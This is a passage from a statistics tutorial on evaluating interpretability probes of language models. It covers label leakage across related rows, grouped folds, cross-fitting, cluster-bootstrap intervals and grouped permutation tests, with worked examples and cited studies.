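With the examples kept together, the best layer reached about 88% accuracy. According to the formula, a leak would lower accuracy most at layers where the label signal is weak. This could make a property that becomes readable gradually seem to appear suddenly at some layer. Yen concludes that accuracy from a leaky split is unusable for choosing a layer. Accuracy isn't a reliable guide even with a clean split. It was higher at layer 20 than at layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82), but on one test of the task Yen cared about, the layer-28 probe had an AUC of 0.98 and the layer-20 probe only 0.63.

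Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared two ways of detecting wrong answers on ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists. Several questions concern the same person, and the 1,077 questions about facts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knows fall into 335 groups. Their own detector removes influential keywords from a question and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. The alternative is a probe on the activations of a middle layer. The AUCs for the Llama model were:

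| Questions | Detector | Grouped by person | Divided at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | Keyword removal | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Facts the model knows | Activation probe | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| All questions | Keyword removal | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| All questions | Activation probe | 0.626 | 0.808 |

The two detectors look almost equally good when questions are divided at random, but keyword removal leads by 0.14 to 0.17 when all questions about a person stay together. Scores this much higher under a random split suggest that the model's right and wrong answers tend to cluster by person, so a detector can score better by recognising the person.

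The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The grouped figures come from five-fold cross-validation and the others from single held-out sets, so the split is not the only difference between them. The paper's text also gives the activation probe's grouped AUCs as 0.730 and 0.646, while the table gives 0.765 and 0.626. With either pair, the probe's gain from random splitting is between 0.14 and 0.18. The table shows the same pattern for Mistral and Qwen models, but according to the text, Tong and colleagues did not complete this comparison for them.

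### What determines the size of the leak

Related rows don't always distort the result. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained linear probes to detect whether an earlier step of an arithmetic problem contained an error. Their 1,400 traces came from 500 base problems, each with a clean version and one or more versions with an inserted error. Across five models, the AUC ranged from 0.991 to 0.997 with ordinary folds and from 0.992 to 0.998 with folds that kept each problem together. The two AUCs were within 0.003 of each other in every model.

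Clean and corrupted versions of a problem have opposite labels, so a leak between them could have lowered the AUC of 0.99, even though there was no room to raise it. The more likely explanation is that the label signal was strong enough to outweigh the leak. Low capacity is an unlikely reason, since the activations had 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, more than the number of traces in the dataset. The grouped check also covers only each model's best layer, where the signal is strongest, so it doesn't show that an ordinary split is safe at other layers. Yen's figure of 24.4% comes from a layer with almost no signal.

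The leak is smaller when the signal is strong or there are more items. In the formula, it is proportional to S/n. If there are G questions and all m prompts of a question share a label, S/n averages (m − 1)/(Gm) under a random split. For 50 questions, this average is 0.010 with two templates and 0.0175 with eight, and it stays below 1/50 however many templates are used. Going from two templates to eight increases the leak by 75%, while doubling the number of questions halves it.

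The probe's capacity also matters. When an activation has more numbers than there are training rows, a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of training labels, including random ones. Yen had 852 activations with 3,584 numbers each. Stronger regularisation or fewer input features make this harder. The ScientistQA results fit this explanation, because the keyword-removal detector compresses its input to 127 features and uses strong regularisation. But that detector also reads different information from the activation probe, which the paper calls linear in one place and an MLP (a small neural network) in another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

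For ordinary siblings split between training and test data, shared labels raise the test score and opposite labels lower it. If the labels within an item are unrelated, the siblings add noise but no bias on average. Sampled answers to the same question usually have partly shared labels, because some questions are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible.

### Making a grouped split

Grouped folds prevent this kind of leak. The procedure has four steps:

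1. **Define the group.** Put every row that comes from the same item in one group, including paraphrases, translations, true and false versions, and repeated traces. If the claim covers new sources, such as new articles, group by source instead. A row that involves two items, such as a question comparing two scientists, belongs with all other rows about either of them. Such links can form chains and make a group large.
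2. **Assign whole groups to folds.** In the running example, each of the five folds gets 10 questions and all 80 of their prompts.
3. **Balance the labels where possible.** The researcher can put five true and five false questions in each fold. When groups differ in size or mix labels, a stratified grouped split, which Tong and colleagues used, keeps the label shares as similar as it can without breaking up a group.
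4. **Count the groups that cross the split.** For each fold, list the group identifiers in the training data and in the test data, and count those on both lists. The count must be zero. The same applies to any validation data used to choose a layer or a setting.

The count is only as reliable as the identifiers. In the companion preprint on predicting correct answers, Kirin checks in code that no question crosses the split, but an earlier version built some identifiers from row numbers that restarted in each part of a dataset. As a result, 195 maths items had identifiers that also belonged to other items and appeared on both sides. A probe that picks the best of several candidate answers was right 66.9% of the time on that split and 62.7% on a split without these items. The drop doesn't measure leakage alone, because the two splits contain different items and Kirin also changed how ties count,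 which lowers such scores by up to 0.8 points.

A more dangerous fault is giving one item two identifiers, because a count of shared identifiers can then be zero even though the item is in both the training and test data. This happens with near-duplicates, such as the same maths problem copied from two websites with different wording. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared their 35,854 problems with three well-known sets of test problems, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. They found no matches, but note that this check misses paraphrased and reformatted copies. To look for these, the researcher can use word overlap or a text-similarity model to find the most similar training prompt for each test prompt, then read the closest pairs. If any are the same question, she should merge their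 groups and split the data again.

Overlap can also come from a second dataset. Subhnil and colleagues sampled at least four traces per problem and kept all traces from the same problem together in either the training or the validation set. They also tested their probes on a second collection of 818 traces in which a single step had made a correct answer almost unreachable. Of these, 815 were also in the first collection, and one of the probes had trained on between 528 and 565 of them, depending on the random seed. They therefore also report that probe's results on only the problems it had not trained on. Checking only the first collection would have found no overlap, so researchers need to check every dataset they use for training or testing.

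### Shortcuts that survive a grouped split

A grouped split ensures that the probe is tested on items it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show what the probe uses to classify them, because a cue that accompanies the label in every item predicts the label just as well in new items.

Kirin's preference study contains an extreme case. Besides the linear probes, it tested a small neural network that reads both replies together, training it on 50,000 pairs and testing it on 8,552 others. The network picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time, but that reply always came first. With the order reversed, accuracy was 19.2%, because the network chose whichever reply came first in about three quarters of the pairs. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. Splitting by pair could not have revealed this bias, because the preferred reply came first in every test pair.

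Question difficulty is a subtler shortcut. In the companion preprint, a probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic questions to predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758. It could have done so partly by detecting features that hard questions share. On 1,164 further questions, the model's confidence in its own tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. The probe scored the correct answer higher about 74% of the time, which supports a narrower claim than the original AUC does.

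The errors that Goel and colleagues inserted into arithmetic problems change the digits, units or length of the text, so a probe might detect those changes instead of the error. They therefore trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUC stayed above 0.91 for every type in every model, so the probe is unlikely to be detecting only the surface features of one type. However, they pooled the clean traces across these tests, so some of the clean test examples may also have been in the training data.

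Templates can also leak between training and test data. When the researcher groups by question, all eight templates still appear in both sets, so her result is only weak evidence of how the probe handles new wordings. Probes can fail badly on new wordings, as did the ones that ranked false negated statements above true ones. She can test new questions in new templates by holding out both at once. For example, she could train on 40 questions in six templates and test on the other 10 questions in the other two. This leaves 240 training prompts and 20 test prompts. She has to set aside the remaining 140 in that round because each shares either its question or its template with the test prompts.

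## Cross-fitting probes and directions, and putting intervals on the result

If the researcher uses a single grouped split and fits a probe on 40 of her 50 questions, she has only 10 left to score it on. Cross-fitting rotates the test fold so that all 50 get scored, but it makes the scores dependent, because each question helps train the probes that score questions in other folds. This makes a confidence interval harder to calculate than it was for the probe she fitted earlier on other questions.

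### The procedure for a probe and for a direction

For a probe, cross-fitting has five steps:

1. Divide the items into K grouped folds and confirm that no item appears in two of them.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the probe on the rest.
3. Apply this probe to every observation in the fold set aside. The results are out-of-fold scores, meaning that they come from a probe fitted without the observation's item.
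4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
5. Compute the statistic from all the out-of-fold scores together, or compute it in each fold and average the results.

For a difference-in-means direction v, fitting only requires the average activations of the true and false training prompts, $\bar h_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{false}}$. The threshold c lies halfway between them:

$$c = v \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar h_{\text{true}} + \bar h_{\text{false}}\right).$$

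A test prompt with activation h gets the score $v \cdot h - c$, and a positive score means "true". A small example has four questions with one prompt each, activations of two numbers, and folds {A, C} and {B, D}.

| Question | Label | Activation | Score from a direction fitted on all four | Out-of-fold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | (3, 1) | +3 | +3.5 |
| B | true | (2, 2) | +1 | −0.5 |
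| C | false | (1, 2) | −1 | +0.5 |
| D | false | (0, 1) | −3 | −3.5 |

The direction computed from all four questions is (2, 0), and it labels all four correctly. The direction from B and D is (2, 1), which labels A correctly and C incorrectly. The direction from A and C is (2, −1), which labels D correctly and B incorrectly. Cross-fitting therefore lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

The same rotation works for steering. In each round, the researcher adds the direction from the training folds to the model's activations on the held-out questions and records how the output changes. Each question then has a paired difference between the outputs with and without steering, using a direction fitted without that question. She should rescale all the directions to one length so that the steering strength doesn't vary between folds.

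Five folds give her five directions, but similarity among them is weak evidence that the direction is real, because any two of her training sets share 30 of their 40 questions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even if the activations had nothing to do with truth, two difference-in-means directions would have a cosine similarity of about 30/40, or 0.75. Comparing directions from two halves of the questions is a much better check, because the halves share no data and the similarity would be near zero without a signal.

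### What belongs inside the training folds

Fitting a probe usually involves more than finding its weights. Every choice that depends on the data should use only the training folds of the current round:

| Choice | What comes from the training folds | What happens if test items contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation of each activation number | Usually a small leak, since scaling uses no labels |
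| Dimensionality reduction | The components or neurons to keep | Small without labels, large if labels guide the selection |
| Layer | Which layer to read | The score is the best of many noisy ones |
| Regularisation | Strength of the penalty | The same, over fewer candidates |
| Threshold | The cut-off between "true" and "false" | Accuracy is too high, while AUC stays the same |
| Sign | Which end of the direction means "true" | A useless direction scores above 50% on average |

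The sign matters for directions that researchers find without labels, such as the one along which activations vary most. If a researcher flips such a direction whenever its test accuracy is below 50%, no result can be worse than chance.

In *crossfit*, Peyrot and Petit (2026) describe a software package for cross-fitting. They list scaling, filling in missing values and selecting features on the full dataset as typical sources of leakage. Their automated test, which is easy to copy, replaces the fitted models with dummy functions that return only the folds they used, and checks that the evaluation fold is never among them. The test covers only what happens inside those functions, so it would miss a scaling step that someone ran on the full dataset beforehand.

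In practice, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy can inflate the result the most. Suppose no layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained any information about truth. With ρ = 0.5, the accuracy at each layer would vary around 50% with a standard error of at least 5.3 points. If the 32 layers were independent, the best one would average about 61%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but even the best of five independent layers would average 56%.

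Inner grouped folds solve this. In each outer round, the researcher divides the 40 training questions into four inner folds of 10 and uses them to cross-fit a probe at every layer. She picks the layer with the best inner accuracy, refits the probe there on all 40 questions, and applies it to the held-out outer fold. Each outer round takes 32 × 4 + 1 = 129 fits, so all five rounds take 645.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, used inner folds in this way to choose among eight models for health data from phones and wearable sensors. In this single-author preprint, participants correspond to items, and each contributes many week-long windows of data. On one dataset, six ways of dividing the participants produced three different winning models. The researcher may likewise select different layers in different outer folds. Her score then measures the procedure of picking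 the best layer by this rule and fitting a probe there, rather than the performance of layer 12. To make a claim about layer 12, she has to fix the layer in advance or choose it using other questions.

### From sample splitting to double machine learning

Statisticians have used cross-validation since the 1970s. The name "cross-fitting" comes from econometrics, where Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, used the method to estimate causal effects. In their main example, an outcome Y depends on a treatment D and on many background variables X:

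$$Y = D\theta + g(X) + U.$$

The goal is to estimate θ, the effect of the treatment. This requires estimating the function g, which is called a nuisance because it is not of interest in itself. A flexible machine learning method can estimate g, but if it uses the same observations as the estimate of θ, it fits some of their noise U. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed a case in which, as the sample grows, the estimate of g fits a tiny and shrinking share of this noise, yet the bias in the estimate of θ grows relative to its standard error. Estimating g on one half of the data and θ on the other removes this bias. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates of θ recovers the precision lost by splitting.

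Their method also uses an orthogonal score, which makes the estimate of θ insensitive to small errors in g. In the example, they predict D from X as well and use the residual. Errors in the two predictions then affect the estimate of θ mainly through their product, which can be negligible even if neither prediction is very good.

Sample splitting applies directly to probing, since a probe's score on a question is misleading if the probe has fitted that question's noise. The orthogonal score doesn't apply when the result is a probe's accuracy, because the probe's errors are part of what the researcher is measuring and leave nothing to correct for. A probe fitted on 40 questions is worse than one fitted on 4,000, whereas the treatment effect θ is the same whether researchers estimate g from 500 observations or 5,000.

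Some interpretability questions have the same structure as the example. A researcher might ask whether a probe's truth score helps predict whether a model will answer correctly, after accounting for the wording of the question. Here the truth score is D, the wording is X, and a text classifier would supply the nuisance function g. She could then use the full method, keeping all observations of a question in the same fold. Estimating the effect of steering with a fitted direction is closer to another problem from this literature, estimating how well a treatment rule works after learning it from data.

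### The fitted probes and the fitting procedure

A cross-fitted accuracy of 75% can estimate different quantities. One is the average accuracy that the researcher's five fitted probes would have on an unlimited supply of new questions, which is a target conditional on her training data. Another is the average accuracy of all the probes she might have fitted if she had repeated the whole procedure on other samples of questions, which is a procedure-level target.

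The claim "layer 12 encodes truth" is closer to the procedure-level target, because another team testing it would probably collect its own questions and fit its own probe. A claim about a particular set of fitted directions needs only the conditional target.

Often the researcher also fits a final probe on all 50 questions, perhaps to use as a monitor. They learn surprisingly little from cross-fitting about how good this particular probe is. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normal noise and fixed input features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. So a cross-validation estimate from a second dataset with the same features and fresh outcomes would be just as good for judging the final model. In their simulations with logistic regression, which many probes use, the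 estimate was only weakly related to the final model's error.

A cross-fitted score is therefore best read as an estimate of how well the procedure does on average. If the score has a standard error of 6 points and individual probes vary around the procedure's average with a standard deviation of 3, the score will typically differ from the final probe's accuracy by $\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2}$, or 6.7 points. The score is also slightly biased because the cross-fitted probes train on 40 questions and the final one trains on 50. Using more folds reduces this bias.

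### Resampling questions with the scores held fixed

The simplest way to combine cross-fitting with the cluster bootstrap is to fit the five probes once and then resample the questions together with their out-of-fold scores. For an accuracy of 75% and ρ = 0.5, this again gives an interval from 66% to 84%.

This procedure measures how much the result depends on which questions the probes were tested on. It omits how much the probes would change with other training questions, because every draw reuses the same five probes. The interval therefore applies mainly to the conditional target.

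The interval can be too narrow even for that target. Alve simulated participants whose data had no relation to their labels, cross-fitted a classifier with grouped folds, and bootstrapped the participants' out-of-fold scores. A 95% interval for the AUC should exclude 0.5 in about 5% of such datasets. It did so in 15% of datasets with 20 participants, 17% of those with 40 and 10% of those with 80. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 datasets, so the differences between them mean little, but overall there were 20 false positives in 140 datasets. Resampling single windows instead of participants produced false positives in about 70% to 80% of datasets.

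Alve's explanation is that the bootstrap ignores the fitting behind the scores. The confusion of two targets can't be the reason here. When labels are pure noise, every classifier has a true AUC of exactly 0.5, so the conditional and procedure-level targets coincide. Small samples probably explain some of the excess, and the rest must come from the links between the out-of-fold scores. (The preprint's own solution is a permutation test that repeats the entire fitting procedure, which the next section covers.)

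### Why folds are not independent replicates

Many papers report the mean over five folds, plus or minus the standard deviation of the fold results divided by $\sqrt{5}$. This isn't a valid standard error because the folds aren't separate experiments. Their training sets overlap, and each fold's test questions are training questions for the other four.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance. Take n independent items in folds of m items each. Let σ² be the variance of one item's error, ω the covariance between the errors of two items in the same fold, and γ the covariance between items in different folds. The cross-validated average then has variance

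$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\omega + (n-m)\,\gamma\right].$$

Errors in the same fold are related because they come from the same fitted model, and errors in different folds are related because their models share training data. Using only two folds doesn't make the errors independent, since each fold is then the training set for the other.

The usual standard error keeps σ² and drops the covariances between errors, which may each be tiny but are numerous. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered, and fitted a regularised logistic regression with ten folds. The usual formula gave a variance 2.65 times too small, and 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. With 90 observations, an average correlation of only about 0.02 between errors is enough to produce that variance ratio.

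The same correlation between her questions would nearly double the variance of the researcher's estimate, because treating the whole dataset as a single cluster of 50 gives a design effect of $1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$. Her standard error would rise from 4.6 to 6.5 points, and her interval would run from 62% to 88%.

She can't estimate this correlation reliably from a single run of cross-validation. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on the errors from one run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every data distribution. Such a formula has to combine products of errors, and the expected value of each product contains the squared average error μ² as well as σ², ω or γ. The correct coefficients for σ², ω and γ are 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1, but μ² cancels only if the coefficients add up to 0.

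The problem shrinks when the model hardly changes between training sets. In Bengio and Grandvalet's experiments with linear regression, σ² accounted for most of the variance in large samples. When the data contained outliers, however, γ still contributed about as much as σ², even with up to 20 observations per parameter. A probe with 4,096 weights and 40 training questions is much further from the large-sample case.

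Bates and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by running cross-validation many times on parts of the data. They hold out one fold, cross-validate within the rest, and compare this inner estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The squared difference reflects the inaccuracy of the inner estimate plus the sampling noise of the held-out fold. They estimate the noise, which is easy to do, subtract it, and average over many random splits. In a table of simulations that includes the example above, their intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones and missed the true error 13% of the time, much closer to the intended 10%. They call this nested cross-validation, but other authors use that name for choosing a layer with inner folds. For grouped data, researchers can apply the method to each question's average error, keeping questions whole in every split.

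### A central limit theorem for cross-fitting

Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, a single-author preprint, takes a different approach and proves when a cross-fitted average is approximately normal despite the links between folds. Its target is the average performance of the fitted models, which is the conditional target. With two folds, n items in total and a standard deviation of σ for the scores in each fold, the standard error is

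$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho_{\text{fold}}}{n}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{fold}}$ is the correlation between the estimation errors of the two folds. Earlier theorems assume that the fitted model hardly depends on any single training item, which forces this correlation towards zero in large samples. The ordinary interval is then correct.

According to Fava, this assumption is most likely to fail in comparisons. When two models end up making nearly the same predictions, the difference between their errors is mostly noise from the training data, and the correlation between folds may not disappear however large the sample. In interpretability, this could happen when a researcher compares probes at neighbouring layers, or compares a probe on activations with an equally good text classifier.

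Fava's theorem allows a weaker form of stability but adds a condition called locality, which means that replacing one training item may change the predictions for similar items but should have little effect on those for dissimilar ones. This is plausible for methods such as random forests, which predict from nearby examples. Fava notes that it can fail for parametric models, where every training item affects the same few parameters and so can change every prediction. A linear probe is parametric, so the theorem offers it little support unless the probe is stable enough for the earlier results to apply. When a probe has far more weights than there are questions, only strong regularisation is likely to make it that stable.

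To estimate the correlation, Fava repeatedly draws half of each fold and trains a model on each half. Fava then tests each model on the other fold, comparing its score on the half that trained the other model with its score on the unused half. The estimate is the average product of the two models' standardised differences. In simulations with no signal, using neural networks and random forests, 95% intervals with this correction covered the true value 94.1% to 95.8% of the time. Intervals that ignored the correlation covered it only 84.5% to 92.8% of the time. If ignoring the correlation was their only fault, the 84.5% figure implies a correlation of about 0.9.

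These simulations had 1,000 or 2,000 independent observations. The theorem assumes independence, so the researcher's sample size is 50, the number of questions. At that size, the result is better evidence that ignoring the correlation is risky than that the correction would work.

### Refitting the probe in every draw

To include the variation from training, the researcher can repeat the whole cross-fitting procedure inside the cluster bootstrap. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, justify this by treating the cross-validated score as a statistic like any other, even though it takes a complicated procedure to compute. Each draw then works as follows:

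1. Draw 50 questions with replacement, keeping all their prompts.
2. Divide the distinct questions in the draw into folds, and put every copy of a question in the same fold.
3. Run the full cross-fitting procedure on this dataset, including scaling and any choice of layer.
4. Store the resulting accuracy.

Step 2 conflicts with the ordinary rule for the cluster bootstrap, which gives each copy of an item its own identifier. If the researcher builds her folds from these new identifiers, copies of one question will end up in both the training and test sets. With 40 training draws, a test question has an exact copy in the training set with probability $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or 55%. The copy has the same labels, so the leak raises the score. She needs to keep the original identifiers for making folds and use the new ones only for calculations such as clustered standard errors.

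Even with correct folds, the bootstrap draws don't quite imitate the original study. A draw of 50 questions contains only about 32 distinct ones, and about 25 of these are in the training folds, compared with 40 in the real data. Probes fitted on fewer questions tend to be less accurate. If the accuracy falls from 75% in the original data to an average of 71% across the draws, a percentile interval will be centred near 71%, which is an artifact of the resampling. A better interval extends 1.96 times the standard deviation of the accuracy across draws on each side of the original 75%. This interval may be somewhat too wide, because probes fitted on fewer distinct questions also vary more.

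Randomly dividing the data into folds also adds noise. Averaging over many divisions within each draw would remove it, but Cai and colleagues note that researchers often use several hundred divisions, which is impractical inside a bootstrap. They instead use a random-effects model, which separates the variation between draws from the variation between divisions of the same draw. Suppose a researcher uses two divisions per draw, the averages for the draws have a standard deviation of 7 points, and divisions of the same draw differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance between draws is then $7^2 - 3^2/2 = 44.5$, so the standard error is 6.7 points.

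A thousand bootstrap draws, each divided twice into five folds, require 10,000 fits. This is easy for a difference-in-means direction and manageable for most linear probes. Choosing among 32 layers with inner folds would raise the number to 1.29 million, which might be reason enough to fix the layer in advance.

If refitting takes too much compute, she can use a single split instead of cross-fitting. A probe fitted on 25 questions and tested on the other 25 has independent test scores, so the ordinary cluster bootstrap applies to that probe. However, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the probe has less training data.

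### Repeated splits and leaving out one question at a time

A cross-fitted score also depends on which questions share a fold. Alve repeated the analysis of two health datasets with different random folds. For 55 participants with wrist sensors, the AUC varied by 0.10 across 23 random splits. For 38 students with phone data, only seven of them positive cases, it ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 across only six splits. A paper based on the second dataset could have reported either a poor classifier or a fairly good one.

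Averaging over repeated grouped splits removes this arbitrariness, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 38 students, or 50 questions. Twenty repeats of five folds give 100 accuracies, and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{100}$ produces a number that shrinks towards zero as more repeats are run, even though the repeats add no new data. Bengio and Grandvalet make the same point about variance estimates. The researcher should first average each question's results over the repeats and then resample questions.

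Leaving out one question at a time removes the need to choose folds. It takes 50 fits, each with 49 training questions, so the probes are close to the final one. Bengio and Grandvalet's impossibility result still applies. This method can also bias the AUC downward when the labels are balanced. If the left-out question is true, the training set has 24 true and 25 false questions, so a probe that has learned only these proportions estimates the probability of "true" at 24/49. If the left-out question is false, the estimate is 25/49. Every true question therefore scores lower than every false one, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. A real signal soon outweighs this bias, but the bias can distort results near chance. Using five folds, each with five true and five false questions, avoids it.

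How the data are divided into folds can matter more than the number of folds. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, cross-fitted a correction to the confidence scores of Laya, a small model that chooses among options. The correction is a single number for each type of question, so it has little capacity to overfit. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.143 to 0.073 with random folds, but only to 0.099 when each fold held out one of the seven source datasets. Across 33 versions of the model, the method helped 31 with random folds but only 21 with a source held out. Folds should therefore hold out whole sources when the claim is about new sources, even if the fitted object is simple.

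### Pooling scores from different folds

Probes trained on different folds can produce scores on different scales. One probe's scores may be higher overall than another's, or more spread out. Accuracy accounts for this if each probe's threshold is set on its own training folds, but a pooled AUC compares scores from different probes directly.

In the four-question example, the true question A scores 3.5 and the false question C scores 0.5 in one fold. In the other fold, the true question B scores −0.5 and the false question D scores −3.5. Each direction ranks the true question above the false one in its test fold, so the average of the two fold AUCs is 1. When the scores are pooled, B falls below C, and the AUC is 0.75.

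Averaging the fold AUCs avoids this comparison, but with ten questions per fold each AUC depends on just five true and five false questions. Some folds may contain only one label. Cai and colleagues mention pooling because a stable ROC curve needs enough cases of both kinds.

As a compromise, Alve replaced each participant's score with its rank within the fold and then pooled the ranks. For the wrist-sensor data, the AUC was 0.928 either way, so differences in scale had not affected the result. This works only if the folds have a similar mix of labels. In a fold with eight true questions and two false ones, most true questions have lower ranks than they would in a balanced fold.

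For a direction, the researcher can remove much of the problem before pooling by subtracting the threshold c and dividing by the standard deviation of the training scores in each round. This correction uses no test data. If the pooled AUC still differs noticeably from the average over folds, she should report both, because neither is exactly the AUC of a single direction applied to all the questions, which would not have this problem.

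## Shuffling labels when observations are grouped

A cross-fitted accuracy of 60% is strong evidence only if the same procedure would rarely reach 60% when the activations have nothing to do with truth. A permutation test estimates how often that would happen by shuffling the labels many times, repeating the analysis each time, and counting how often the result is at least as good as the real one. The test requires exchangeability, which means that if there is no effect, rearranging the labels in the chosen way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. When several observations share an item, shuffling labels freely across rows usually violates this condition.

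### A permutation test by hand

This example reuses the four questions, with two prompts each, from the section on resampling. Questions A and B are true, and C and D are false. An existing probe scored A's prompts 0.90 and 0.80, B's 0.70 and 0.40, C's 0.60 and 0.55, and D's 0.20 and 0.10. The true prompts average 0.70 and the false ones 0.36, a difference of 0.34.

If the scores had nothing to do with truth, any two of the four questions could equally well have been the true ones. That gives six possible labellings:

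| Questions labelled true | Difference in mean score |
|---|---|
| A and B (the real labels) | 0.34 |
| A and C | 0.36 |
| A and D | −0.06 |
| B and C | 0.06 |
| B and D | −0.36 |
| C and D | −0.34 |

Two of the six differences are at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. Shuffling the eight rows freely allows 70 labellings, and only four of them reach 0.34, which gives a p-value of 0.057. The result now looks nearly significant only because most of the 70 labellings give the two prompts of a question different labels, which the design never allowed. Splitting questions this way averages out the differences between them and pulls the shuffled results towards zero.

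The researcher's full dataset has 25 true and 25 false questions with eight prompts each. Suppose the probe's scores have a variance of 1 and ρ is 0.5. With no real effect, the difference between the two class means has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{1 + 7 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.21.$$

Shuffling rows freely removes the correlation within questions and gives the shuffled difference a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/200}$, or 0.10. An observed difference of 0.25 then has a two-sided p-value of about 0.01, compared with about 0.24 if she shuffles labels between questions. At the 5% level, free shuffling would give a false positive in about 36% of studies where no effect exists.

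Accuracy behaves the same way. Suppose the probe labels half the questions true, gives all eight prompts of a question the same label, and gets 60% right. Shuffling labels between questions gives accuracies with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 13% of them reach 60%. Shuffling rows gives a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, which puts 60% four standard deviations above chance and makes the control too easy to beat. A single shuffled run, which many papers report as a control, is not very informative either, because even with correctly shuffled labels it could easily give 43% or 57%.

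### Which labels to shuffle

The shuffle should produce only labellings that the study could have had:

| Label pattern | Example | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| All observations of an item share a label | One proposed answer per question, in eight templates | Move labels between items, giving all rows of an item the same new label |
| Every item has true and false observations | A true and a false version of each fact | Swap labels within the item |
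| Every item has observations from several classes | Eight prompts about one scenario, with four possible labels | Draw one relabelling of the classes per item |
| Labels are partly shared | Four sampled answers per question, some correct | Depends on the claim |

When labels vary within an item, free shuffling makes the opposite error and gives p-values that are too large. Suppose each of the 50 questions has four true and four false prompts, again with a variance of 1 and ρ = 0.5. Every question contributes equally to both class means, so its level cancels, and the null standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5/200}$, or 0.07. Free shuffling still gives 0.10, because it puts more true labels on some questions than on others, so their levels no longer cancel. A difference of 0.17 then has a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.016. If the true difference is 0.2, the correct test detects it in 81%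 of studies and the free shuffle in 52%.

Swapping labels row by row within an item isn't always enough. If a question has one right and one wrong answer and both appear in all eight templates, the eight true–false differences are likely to be similar because they come from the same two answers. The researcher should toss one coin per question and swap all eight pairs or none, just as the wild cluster bootstrap reverses the signs of a whole cluster at once.

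Sampled answers are harder to handle because answers to the same question only partly share labels. Shuffling the labels within each question keeps the number of correct answers per question, so a probe that has learned only which questions are hard will still score above chance in every shuffled run. Scoring above this null distribution shows that the probe can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. The researcher can instead move each question's whole set of labels to another question with the same number of answers to test whether the probe predicts correctness at all, including through difficulty.

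Alve, whose items are people wearing activity sensors, notes that studies with known blocks, such as sites, families or matched pairs, also have to shuffle labels within those blocks. One of his checks created blocks by matching patients and controls on how long they had worn the sensor. He hadn't completed the permutation test for the matched data, so he reported the matched AUC of 0.89 without a p-value instead of using one from the unmatched data. The same restriction applies when items differ greatly in size. If false questions tend to have more prompts than true ones, shuffling labels only between questions of similar size avoids confusing whether a question is true with how many prompts it has.

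### The p-value and the limit set by few items

With 50 questions there are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose which 25 are true, so the researcher draws a random sample of them. If b of B shuffled results are at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings and keep the p-value above zero. In Alve's data on students' phone use, 9 of 57 shuffled results matched or exceeded the real AUC, so p = 10/58, or 0.17. In his wrist-sensor data, none of 201 did, so p = 1/202, or 0.005. More shuffles might have lowered the second p-value and would have made the first more precise, since 57 shuffles only narrow it to between about 0.09 and 0.29.

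The number of items limits how small the p-value can be, and adding shuffles or templates does not lower that limit. Six true/false pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 swaps, so the smallest possible p-value for a fixed probe is 1/64, or 0.016. For a fitted probe it is 2/64, or 0.031, because reversing every label produces a mirror-image probe with the same accuracy on the reversed labels. About 625 of 20,000 random swaps would therefore reproduce the real result. The wild cluster bootstrap with six clusters has the same limit of 0.031. If six questions have one label each, there are only 20 ways to choose three of them as true, so the limit is 0.05 for a fixed probe and 0.10 for a fitted one.

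### True/false swaps with the layer scan repeated

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used swaps within pairs to test whether a single direction separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The main dataset of this single-author preprint has 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The analysis runs as follows:

1. Record the activation at the full stop that ends each sentence, at all 29 layers (counting the input embeddings as one).
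2. Divide the pairs into five folds, keeping both sentences of a pair together.
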